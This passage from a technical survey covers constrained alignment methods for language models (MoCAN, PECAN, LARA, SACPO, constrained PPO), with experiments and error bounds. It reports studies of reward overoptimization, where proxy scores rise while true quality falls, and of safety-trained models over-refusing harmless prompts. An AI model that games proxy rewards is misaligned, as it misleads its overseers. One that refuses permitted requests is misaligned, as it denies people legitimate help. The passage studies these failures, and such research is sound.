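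Huang and colleagues' first algorithm is MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization). It scores a stored set of reference responses, finds λ by gradient descent on the estimated dual function, and relabels a set of response pairs according to r − λc. A single DPO run on the relabelled pairs then produces the final policy. MoCAN draws each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which avoids the distortion that fixed labels cause in Constrained DPO.

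The experiments started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. For the search, the reference policy wrote 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The constraint was a safety margin relative to the reference policy. Huang and colleagues chose eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, where a negative margin allows the policy to become less safe. They computed λ for each margin, trained a model with β = 0.1, and measured its safety gain on the test prompts:

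| λ | Predicted safety gain | Gain of the trained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within their intervals, the last of them at the edge. The other two lie just below, so those models were a little safer than predicted. Going by the interval midpoints, the models for the three strictest margins fell short of their predicted safety gains by 0.1 to 0.2, which is small compared with gains of 4 or 5. No earlier method in this family could predict before training how safe the model would be.

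The test is limited, though, because the same cost model produced the predictions and scored the trained models, on prompts from the same dataset. Agreement therefore shows that the search predicted the cost model's scores after DPO training, but not that people would judge the responses to be that much safer.

Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of stored data. The estimated λ stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially when the margin was strict. They conclude that the number of responses per prompt deserves more attention than the number of prompts.

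### When a few responses carry all the weight

The estimate needs so many responses because the weights grow exponentially with the combined score. At β = 0.1, raising a response's combined score by 1 multiplies its weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Unless the scores are very close together, one or two of the 128 responses to a prompt carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate describes a policy that picks the highest-scoring of the 128.

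The published predictions are consistent with this. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the predicted gain rises by 6.5 per unit of λ. If the search used the same β = 0.1 as the training, the formula for g″ implies that the cost of the reweighted responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 in this range, and about 0.3 between λ = 1.25 and λ = 2.

The exact tilted policy can put most of its probability on excellent responses that the reference policy writes once in ten thousand attempts, and 128 samples will almost never include one. A real DPO run doesn't reach that policy either, because it trains for only a few passes over a fixed set of pairs. The close match between predicted and trained safety may therefore be partly due to two offsetting errors, since the sample is too small and the training too short to reach the true optimum. Repeating the predictions with several thousand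 responses per prompt would test this by showing whether they move away from the trained models' results.

Too few responses can also push λ in either direction. Suppose many prompts all have the three possible responses from the worked example, and the reference policy generates only two responses to each. Most of these pairs lack harmful compliance, which the reference policy produces only 20% of the time, so the estimate understates how strongly the reward favours it. With a budget of zero, the search then returns λ ≈ 0.27 instead of 0.51. The exact tilted policy for this lower λ has an expected cost of about 1.0, well over the budget.

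For a strict budget the error reverses, because the sample is missing the safest responses. However high λ is, reweighting the two responses can't bring the average cost below −1.48, the cost of the safer one. The real policy could get as close to −2 as required. A budget of −1.4 would therefore need a far higher λ in the sample than in reality, and a budget of −1.5 would look impossible. This matches the pattern Huang and colleagues found with strict margins. An inflated λ errs towards caution, but the example shows that a developer can't count on the error going in that direction.

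Collecting more prompts doesn't remove this error, because every prompt's estimate is biased in the same direction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their slope estimate and observe that the estimate stabilises once the number of responses is large enough.

The theory offers little help in deciding how many are enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* bounds the sampling error for K responses per prompt by an expression whose largest term is

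C · exp( 4(R + ΛC) / β ) / (2√K),

where R and C are the largest possible sizes of the reward and cost, and Λ is the highest λ under consideration. If all three are 1 and β = 1, getting this term below 1 takes over two million responses per prompt. At β = 0.1 it takes about 10^69. Real errors are far smaller than this worst case, but the exponential dependence on 1/β is a fair warning, since a weak KL penalty makes the search for λ much less reliable.

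A quick check is to compute 1 / Σ w_i², which is roughly the number of responses that contribute to a prompt's estimate. If this is close to 1 for most prompts, the computed λ corresponds to best-of-K selection and is best treated as a starting guess.

### PECAN: log-ratios in place of score models

Huang and colleagues' second algorithm, PECAN, is the preference-based version and needs no reward or cost model. It first uses DPO to train two policies from the reference policy, π_r on the helpfulness pairs and π_s on the harmlessness pairs. By the same argument as in Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO, β log( π_r / π_ref ) can then replace r, and β log( π_s / π_ref ) can replace −c. PECAN puts these log-ratios into the dual function and solves for λ as before. It then relabels the pairs with the combined log-ratios and trains the final policy with a third DPO run.

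The log-ratios have no fixed zero point, so PECAN uses a margin relative to the reference policy instead of an absolute budget. The average of log( π_s / π_ref ) under the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_s), which PECAN can estimate from stored responses alone. An extension handles policies trained with different KL strengths, so a developer who already has a helpful model and a safe model, and knows the β used for each, can skip the first two runs.

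In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute to PECAN's log-ratios. They found that on held-out pairs, preference probabilities from the reward and cost models generally predicted annotators' choices more accurately than those from the two DPO policies. This is unsurprising, because a reward model only has to fit the comparisons, whereas a DPO policy must also generate fluent text, and its training stops before the log-ratios settle.

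It is not known whether PECAN meets its safety margin. Huang and colleagues left it out when they compared predicted safety with safety after training, reasoning that it doesn't use the models that define the margin. Scoring its responses with the cost model would still have been informative. The test matters more for PECAN than for MoCAN because an error in the log-ratios affects PECAN twice, first in the choice of λ and then in the labels for the final run.

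### Errors in the cost model

Even a perfect search and a perfect training run inherit the cost model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues bound the damage. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the cost model's estimate of the difference between two reference responses to the same prompt. With high probability, the trained policy's true safety gain misses the required margin by at most

(ε / √2) · (1 + √M),

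where M is the average of (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))² over reference responses. M equals 1 if the policy hasn't moved and grows as it moves away. The result assumes that the true optimum still satisfies the constraint when the imperfect models score it.

For the budget-zero policy in the worked example, M is 1.30 and the shortfall is at most 1.5ε. A policy that always picks the best of 128 responses has M ≈ 64, which raises the limit to 6.4ε. The limit rises because ε measures accuracy on typical reference responses, while a policy far from the reference concentrates on unusual ones. A cost model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about those. The main statement of the theorem includes M in a constant, which obscures the fact that the bound gets weaker as training changes the model more.

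Dai and colleagues could partly correct such errors by labelling the latest model's responses between rounds. MoCAN sets λ before training, using only scores of the reference model's responses, and does not evaluate the trained policy afterwards.

### Adjusting the multiplier after training

The obvious fix is to measure the trained policy's cost and correct λ if the cost misses the budget. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang et al., 2025) turns this into an iterated form of dual alignment for parametrised policies, which are the policies that a network with shared weights can represent. Each iteration trains the policy for the current λ and then uses that policy's own cost to update λ.

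The measured cost now gives the slope of a different dual function, in which the maximum is over the network's policies instead of all possible ones. This function is also convex, because the Lagrangian for any one policy is a straight line in λ and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. The search for λ is therefore still a convex problem, even though training the network is not a concave one. However, the network may be unable to represent the tilted policy, and each training run may stop short of the best policy the network can represent.

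Constrained DPO already follows much the same loop. Its weakness is that every correction of λ takes another round of training. It would make sense to combine the two approaches: the closed-form search finds a good starting value with very little computation, and one or two corrections based on measurement could then remove most of the remaining error. In the MoCAN experiments, the trained models landed within about 0.4 of the target, so even one correction might have been unnecessary.

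### Guarantees for multipliers computed from preference data

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, first released in April 2026, studies how good a precomputed multiplier can be when the scores are learned from a limited number of comparisons. The "oracles" are separate sources of preferences. In the motivating example, one group's preferences define the reward to maximise and a protected group's preferences define a minimum level of welfare, but the same mathematics applies to helpfulness and safety. The method fits both scores to stored comparisons and then searches over λ alone.

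Stated in terms of cost, let ε_r and ε_c be the largest errors in the fitted reward and cost. After T steps of gradient descent on the estimated dual function, the policy exceeds its budget by at most

ε_c + LR / (T + 1),

where R is an upper limit on λ and L limits how fast the slope changes. The second term disappears with more steps, while the first can only shrink with more data. This is a last-iterate guarantee.

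A more cautious version of the algorithm removes the excess. It lowers the budget by ε_c before starting, halves the search range T times, and returns the upper end of the final range, where the estimated cost is within the tightened budget. As long as the error estimates hold, the true expected cost is then within the original budget. If no policy can meet the tightened budget, the algorithm stops and reports that instead of returning a policy it can't vouch for. The price of this safety is a loss in the objective of at most

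min( 2ε_r, ε_r² / (2β) ) + 2Rε_c + LR² / 2^T.

In this formula, the effect of a small error in the reward is proportional to the square of the error, because the objective is flat near its optimum. The effect of an error in the cost is proportional to the error itself, multiplied by the limit on λ. By this measure, a developer with money for more annotation should spend it on the cost model first, particularly if the budget is strict and λ is high.

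The assumptions are demanding. Both scores must be linear functions of known features of the text, the set of responses must be finite, and the algorithm must compute expectations over the tilted policy exactly. The paper acknowledges that this last requirement is substantial for unrestricted language generation. The error estimates also contain a factor of roughly e^(2B), where B is an upper bound on the size of the scores. In the paper's experiment, the fitted value of B was about 116, which makes the factor about 10^100, so the main form of the guarantee places no limit on the error.

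The experiment tests the solver without training a language model. It uses about 74,000 training prompts and 7,000 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two stored responses, and the "policy" is the probability of choosing one or the other. Here the solver maximises safety subject to a required level of helpfulness, set 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest attainable. On the training prompts, the search cut the shortfall in helpfulness from 0.24 to 0.0006 and raised the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. There was no shortfall on the test prompts. These results are based on the fitted scores, and the theorems don't cover the improvised step size or the averaged λ used in the runs.

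### LARA: applying the multiplier at decoding

If λ is available in advance, it can be used without training the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the reference policy's weights unchanged and uses the score r − λc to choose among its responses. The simplest version is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N complete responses and the user sees the one with the highest score.

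The experiments used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. To find λ, the researchers had each model generate 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values. This choice protects against an unlucky draw of prompts. The researchers present it as protection against a mismatch between these prompts and those of later users, but resampling the same 2,000 prompts can't show what would happen with prompts from a different population.

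For the Llama model with N = 20, they then varied the budget:

| Budget | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | – |

Selecting on reward alone gave an average cost of −3.5, so the loosest budget needed no penalty. As the budget tightened, λ rose slowly and then very steeply, and no multiplier was high enough to meet a budget of −5. The floor in the two-response example therefore also appears with a real model. The reference policy can surely write safer answers than these, but not reliably within 20 attempts. Where the constraint applied, the average cost usually ended about 0.13 below the budget, as expected with a deliberately high λ.

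Best-of-N selection also makes the search a closer match to the deployed system. In MoCAN, the search's main weakness is that K responses per prompt only roughly approximate a tilted policy that draws on all possible responses. In LARA, the deployed system itself chooses from N sampled responses, so if N equals K, the search evaluates very nearly the system that will run. The paper therefore recommends an N of at least K.

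The correspondence is not quite exact, although the paper treats it as exact. Best-of-N always takes the top response, while the tilted policy spreads its probability across responses according to β. Sampling one of the N responses with weights w_i would match the search more closely. The two rules hardly differ when β is small.

LARA can also steer the model one token at a time, which avoids writing 20 full responses. At each step it adds a multiple of the score to the log-probability of each candidate token. Here λ is only a heuristic, because the tilted policy's probability for the next token depends on every way the response could continue, and no decoder can average over all of those. Two methods that scored unfinished responses with reward models, ARGS and PARGS, produced less helpful responses than the fine-tuned starting model. A third, CD-Q, did better by training a network to predict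 the eventual score from a partial response.

On 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, with learned models as judges, best-of-20 at the computed λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods without training. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, however, ratings were almost the same at λ = 0, the computed value of 0.6 and a deliberately excessive 2.0. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Its two ratings may therefore be close to a single measure of quality.

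That explanation is plausible, but the data also fit a less favourable one. The cost models used for selection and for testing learned from closely related annotations, so selection could be improving the scores from both models without making the answers noticeably safer to an outside reader. Human ratings of the same responses at the three values of λ would help show which explanation is right.

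## Aligning in steps: first for reward, then for cost

MoCAN trains the policy on r − λc, so every stored response needs both a reward and a cost. Stepwise alignment uses the two separately, training the policy first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that the two runs together have the same optimum as one run on r − λc. They call their algorithm SACPO.

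### Two tilts make one

The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), which splits into exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). Applying the first factor and rescaling gives π_r, the best policy for reward alone. Applying the second to π_r gives

π_λ(y | x) = π_r(y | x) · exp( −c(x, y) / (β/λ) ) / Y(x),

where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the solution to another KL-penalised problem, with −c as the reward, π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the KL strength.

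In the three-response example with β = 1 and λ = 0.51, the second step works out as follows:

| Response | After the reward step | exp(−0.51c) | Product | After the cost step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3% | 2.77 | 0.078 | 13% |
| Cautious help | 21% | 1.67 | 0.345 | 59% |
| Harmful compliance | 76% | 0.22 | 0.166 | 28% |

The last column is the policy that the search over λ found for a budget of zero. Starting with the cost gives the same result, as long as each score keeps its own KL strength (here 1 for the reward and about 1.96 for the cost). The cost step then gives 61% refusals, 37% cautious help and 2% harmful compliance, and the reward step changes these to 13%, 59% and 28%.

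So λ affects only the KL strength of the cost run. If β = 0.1, a cost run at strength 0.1 corresponds to λ = 1, and one at 0.01 to λ = 10. Each further constraint would add a run with its own multiplier. The argument depends on the exponential form that the KL penalty produces, and Wachi and colleagues note that the argument fails for other measures of divergence.

### What each run needs

When both runs use DPO, the first is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs. The second trains on the harmlessness pairs with the same loss as Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO, which came out a year later and adds a loop that updates λ.

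Each run uses only one kind of label, so the two datasets don't need to share prompts or responses. A developer can also check the model between the runs, or skip the first run by starting from a published model already trained for helpfulness. *BSO* counts the multi-stage pipeline as a drawback.

The datasets can even have different formats. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is an alternative to DPO that needs no pairs, only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable. It compares the policy's log-ratio with a baseline ν, equal to β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

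u = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − ν.

The loss is w₊(1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response and w₋(1 − σ(−u)) for an undesirable one, where w₊ and w₋ are chosen weights. Training therefore makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

Wachi and colleagues also apply the two-step argument to KTO, but KTO's optimum is not the tilted policy. Suppose annotators call a response safe 70% of the time and both weights are 1. For a fixed ν, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows, so no finite u minimizes it. DPO with noisy labels does have a finite optimum, which reflects how often annotators prefer each response. The identity therefore justifies running DPO twice better than it justifies combining DPO with KTO.

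### The effect of λ

The main experiments used the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF and more than 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF study. Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts because, when GPT-4 judged both qualities on dangerous prompts, it tended to rate safe models as more helpful than people did.

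Training on helpfulness alone with DPO gave a win rate of 79.2% for helpfulness and 49.0% for harmlessness. Training on harmlessness alone, at a KL strength of 0.01, gave 60.5% and 81.1%. The table shows the two-step models, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it. All of them had β = 0.1 in the first run:

| λ | KL strength of second run | DPO, then DPO | KTO, then DPO | DPO, then KTO |
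|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 73.1% / 57.2% | 73.4% / 67.6% | 66.0% / 52.4% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 72.2% / 69.7% | 68.1% / 73.0% | 55.6% / 53.0% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 68.5% / 80.5% | 72.5% / 78.9% | 47.9% / 49.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 62.7% / 79.3% | 59.5% / 85.6% | 49.8% / 45.4% |

With two DPO runs, raising λ up to 4 made the model more harmless but less helpful. Raising it to 10 reduced helpfulness further without improving harmlessness, and the model scored about the same as one trained on harmlessness alone. At λ = 1, the model still helped with some harmful requests. When asked how to cheat in an exam, it suggested having a friend sit it, while the λ = 10 model advised against cheating.

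KTO worked well for the helpfulness step but badly for the harmlessness step. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO is unsuited to safety training but don't establish why. The lack of a finite optimum could contribute, although it should also cause problems in the helpfulness step.

Beaver-v1, the first Safe RLHF model, scored 59.6% for helpfulness and 69.2% for harmlessness. Two DPO runs at λ = 2 matched its harmlessness with 13 points more helpfulness, and at λ = 4 they beat it on both. The reported standard deviations are mostly about one point, but they reflect only the variation across three GPT-4 scorings of each response. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The 13-point gain is therefore fairly convincing, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

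A later comparison in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* favours that paper's own fixed-penalty method. On 1,172 prompts, SACPO gave 922 safe responses, 783 of which were also helpful. The penalty method gave a similar number of safe responses, but its average reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was 0.62, against 0.43 for SACPO. Because λ shifts SACPO's balance so much, results at one value of λ are weak evidence about the rest of its trade-off curve.

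### Does the order matter?

Wachi and colleagues also trained for harmlessness first, at a KL strength of 0.01, and then for helpfulness at four different strengths:

| KL strength of helpfulness run | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| 0.025 | 63.8% | 76.1% |
| 0.05 | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |

The paper prints the last strength as 0.05, but its list of settings implies 0.1. It concludes that the order generally makes little difference and treats the poor result at 0.01 as a gap between theory and practice.

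Most of these models can't be used to test the theory, because their optima differ from those of the models trained in the other order. Only one pair has the same target, with strength 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness first gave 62.7% and 79.3%, and training for harmlessness first gave 67.2% and 80.7%. The choice of prompts alone could produce differences this large, so the one fair comparison is consistent with the theory, though it includes only a single pair of runs.

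The model with strength 0.01 in both runs had a much weaker KL penalty on the reward than any model trained in the other order. It ended up less helpful than the model it started from, and its harmlessness score varied by 7.4 points between repeated GPT-4 ratings. Over-training is a more likely explanation for these results than the order of the steps.

### When the first step is inexact

The identity holds only if the first run reaches π_r exactly. If that run makes one response ten times too rare relative to another, the error remains even when the second run is exact.

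How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose the first run in the three-response example overshoots, leaving 0.1% refusals, 2% cautious help and 97.9% harmful compliance. The cost step with λ = 0.51 then gives an expected cost of 2.4, far above the budget of zero. Raising λ to about 1.18 corrects most of the error, giving 10% refusals, 62% cautious help and 28% harmful compliance.

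No choice of λ helps much if the first run has nearly eliminated the useful safe response. For example, if the first run produces a policy with 3% refusals, 0.1% cautious help and 96.9% harmful compliance, the second meets the budget at λ ≈ 0.77 with 59% refusals and 40% harmful compliance. The final policy's expected reward is 1.61, about the same as the untrained reference policy's and below the true optimum of 2.30, even though each step looks successful on its own measure.

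DPO has an advantage over PPO here because the harmlessness pairs already contain safe responses. The second run can raise the probability of these responses even if the first-step policy would almost never generate them, while PPO would have to sample them first. But the KL penalty limits how far the second run should raise a response's probability, so a very rare response may stay rare.

The Alpaca experiments show no sign of this failure. The helpfulness run barely changed harmlessness, and the second run raised it about as much as training on harmlessness alone did. Wachi and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, using separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness. In that test, the first run made the model much less harmless, and the second greatly improved harmlessness while slightly reducing helpfulness. In a third experiment, with Pythia-6.9B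 and PKU-SafeRLHF, the second run improved harmlessness without reducing helpfulness.

### Refusals on harmless prompts

A flaw of the second run is that it reduces helpfulness on harmless AlpacaEval prompts, from 79.2% after the first run to 73.1% at λ = 1 and 62.7% at λ = 10. The possible responses to such a prompt should have similar costs, and if the costs were equal, the exact cost step would leave the policy for that prompt unchanged at any λ. Small cost differences may account for part of the fall, since at a KL strength of 0.01, a difference of only 0.03 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 20.

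*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study from the same group, found a side effect that could explain more of it. Safety training greatly raised the scores of tokens that begin refusals, even when the prompts were random tokens, so the models had partly learned to refuse regardless of the question. The study's remedy estimates this bias at each position in the response and subtracts it while the model generates text. This made the models more helpful while maintaining safety, and needed no further training.

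Tran and colleagues also tested how the second run's settings affect safety, again with the Alpaca-7B reproduction and β = 0.1 in the first run. Lowering the KL strength improved safety much more than training for longer did, and the benefit of longer training often levelled off. Both changes tended to reduce helpfulness, and combining a low KL strength with too much training sometimes produced corrupted text.

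Cleaning the training data had much the same effect as raising λ. A safety classifier rated the supposedly safer response as clearly less safe in 577 of the 26,872 training pairs. Removing those pairs made the trained models noticeably safer at the same settings but also less helpful, so the results stayed on roughly the same trade-off curve.

Their safety tests cast doubt on win rates as a measure of safety. A model can beat Alpaca-7B on most prompts and still give many harmful answers, because Alpaca-7B is a poor standard. Tran and colleagues therefore had classifiers judge each response on its own, using 68 prompts from each of 66 categories of harm. Most Safe RLHF and SACPO models were safer overall than their starting point but remained weak in particular categories, especially adult content. Only Beaver-v2 was adequately safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the starting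 model. Adult-content examples were about as common in the training data as examples of other harms and did not look especially poor in quality, so inspecting the data would not have predicted the weakness in that category.

### What the bounds assume

Wachi and colleagues bound how far SACPO can fall short on safety and on the KL-penalised reward. They assume that the true reward and cost are linear functions of known features of the text, that all scores lie between −B and B, and that Slater's condition holds. They also treat the final policy as the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so the bounds don't cover errors in the training runs.

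The bound on excess cost is

α · E[ U_c · exp( (2/β) · ( α(U_r + λ*U_c) + |λ* − λ̂| · B ) ) ].

U_r and U_c measure how poorly the two datasets cover a response, α depends on the required confidence, λ* is the correct multiplier, and λ̂ is the one used. The average is over the optimal policy's responses. With β = 0.1 and B = 1, an error of 0.5 in the multiplier is enough to make the bound about 22,000 times larger. The bound is the same whether the multiplier is too high or too low by the same amount, although a higher multiplier makes the exact policy safer.

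The theorem also assumes that the policy meets the safety requirement according to the estimated cost. Checking this requires a cost with a meaningful zero point, which harmlessness pairs alone don't supply. The experiments set no budget and measured only win rates, so they don't test whether SACPO can keep the cost within a budget.

The reward bound has a different weakness. It doesn't shrink to zero as the estimates improve. Even with perfect scores and the correct multiplier, it allows a loss of λ*(B + b), where b is the cost budget. In the three-response example, B must be at least 4, so the bound allows a loss of about 2.0. The actual loss would be zero, and the optimum improves on the reference policy by only 0.53.

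### Choosing λ by merging weights

SACPO does not update λ during training. Wachi and colleagues argue that repeated training runs would take too much computation and that measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy to guide the updates. Their practical version, P-SACPO, trains just two models: the helpful policy π_r, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a cautious policy with a deliberately high multiplier λ̄. It then averages the two models' weights, giving a share q to the cautious model.

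There is an exact way to combine the two policies:

π_(qλ̄)(y | x) ∝ π_r(y | x)^(1 − q) · π_λ̄(y | x)^q.

Averaging the log-probabilities of whole responses and rescaling thus gives the tilted policy for qλ̄. In the three-response example, averaging the λ = 0 and λ = 1 policies equally in this way gives 13%, 58% and 29%, which is exactly the policy for λ = 0.5. Averaging network weights would do the same only if log-probabilities changed roughly linearly as the weights moved from one model to the other, which no theorem guarantees. Wachi and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that weight averaging works well for models that share a base model.

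They merged the helpful DPO model with the λ = 10 model:

| Share q of the cautious model | λ if merging were exact | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

The merged models don't match models trained at the corresponding λ. The model trained directly at λ = 4 scored 80.5% on harmlessness, while the merged model with a nominal λ of 5 scored only 65.1%. But merging seems to give a better trade-off. At q = 0.75, the merged model scored higher on both measures than the model trained at λ = 2, though by only 4 and 7 points. Perhaps averaging removes much of the second run's tendency to refuse harmless requests while keeping most of its effect on dangerous ones.

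Merging separate helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models worked less well. One such mixture scored 75.9% on helpfulness, almost the same as the q = 0.75 model, but only 61.7% on harmlessness. The second run therefore seems to benefit from starting from the helpful policy.

Huang and colleagues object that SACPO sets λ conservatively and so may not solve the original constrained problem. They are right about the cautious model on its own. In the three-response example with a budget of zero, using λ = 1 instead of 0.51 lowers the expected reward from 2.30 to 1.58 and leaves much of the permitted cost unused. P-SACPO is meant to recover some of this loss by merging, but in its published experiments q was chosen without reference to a budget. Huang and colleagues did not use SACPO as a baseline, so they don't show how much the conservative choice hurts performance in practice. Their conference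 slides also list SACPO among earlier methods whose problems include unstable iterative training, but this complaint hardly applies to SACPO because it has no multiplier updates.

A developer could answer the main objection by measuring the merged models. With a trustworthy cost model, the developer would sample responses at several values of q and choose the smallest q that meets the budget. This takes fairly little compute because, with merging, each new value of q needs fresh samples but no further training.

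## Constraints as a defence against reward overoptimization

Every method so far relies on reward and cost models trained on a limited number of human judgements. Their scores only approximate what the annotators care about, and training that optimizes an approximate score hard eventually produces responses whose scores exceed their quality. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two typical examples: wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise its score.

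### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

By 2022 researchers had often seen overoptimization, but measuring it carefully would have taken a great many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained and validated proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

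The gold score followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Then

best-of-n selection: gold score = d · (a − k · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − k · log d),

where a and k are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2k), and the second where log d = a/k − 1. With reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger proxy helped mainly by lowering k, which moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, so it passed a real test of prediction.

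Training the proxy reward model on more comparisons also improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their settings.

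They also show that ordinary noise can't explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, then selecting responses whose proxy score is 3 points higher still raises the gold score by 2 points on average. A fall in the gold score therefore requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

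### A target for each reward

One defence is to collect new human ratings throughout training and stop when they begin to fall. This is expensive, and it works badly with several reward models because each one stops being useful at a different point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) instead gives each reward its own target, called a proxy point, beyond which a higher reward goes with lower true quality. Lagrange multipliers hold each reward at its target.

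The experiments are small. They train GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. The first of two rewards, METEOR, compares the generated line with the original by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second uses a classifier to check whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other measures instead of human ratings. Three measured overlap with the original line and three measured diversity. They chose this metric so that both rewards would show overoptimization, not to model human preferences.

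To find the proxy points, they first trained PPO on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. However, training on one reward also changes the other, so a peak found this way depends on the other reward's value at that point.

For example, suppose that two rewards u and v determine true quality as 2u − u² + 2v − v² − uv, and that training on either reward raises the other by half as much. A run on u alone reaches its best quality, 1.29, at u ≈ 0.86 and v ≈ 0.43. A run on v alone reaches the same peak with the two values swapped. Setting both targets to 0.86 gives a quality of only 1.22, worse than either run at its peak. Quality is highest, at 1.33, when both rewards are 0.67.

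Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across all combinations of METEOR and intent, leaving out regions with little data, and took its highest point. The METEOR and intent values at this point differed from the two separate peaks and worked better as targets. Their published settings list targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

### Constrained versions of PPO

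There are several ways to turn the targets into a training problem:

| Method | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of rewards | KL divergence at or below a limit |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance of the rewards from their targets | None |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at or below its target, KL divergence at or below a limit |
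| μ-PPO | Minimise the KL divergence from the initial policy | Each reward at or above its target |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise the KL divergence from the initial policy | Each reward equal to its target |

Even the ordinary PPO baseline includes a constraint. As is common practice, it strengthens the KL penalty when the divergence is above a limit and weakens it when the divergence is below that limit, so the penalty's strength behaves like a Lagrange multiplier.

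μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles of reward and KL divergence. Without constraints, their best policy would be the initial one. The multipliers push each reward up to its target, and the objective keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point. In μ-PPO, however, a reward can still pass its target if training on the other reward raises it.

ξ-PPO prevents this by letting the multipliers change sign. With N rewards, the policy trains on the combined advantage

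A = ( N − Σ w_i ) · A_KL + Σ w_i · A_i,

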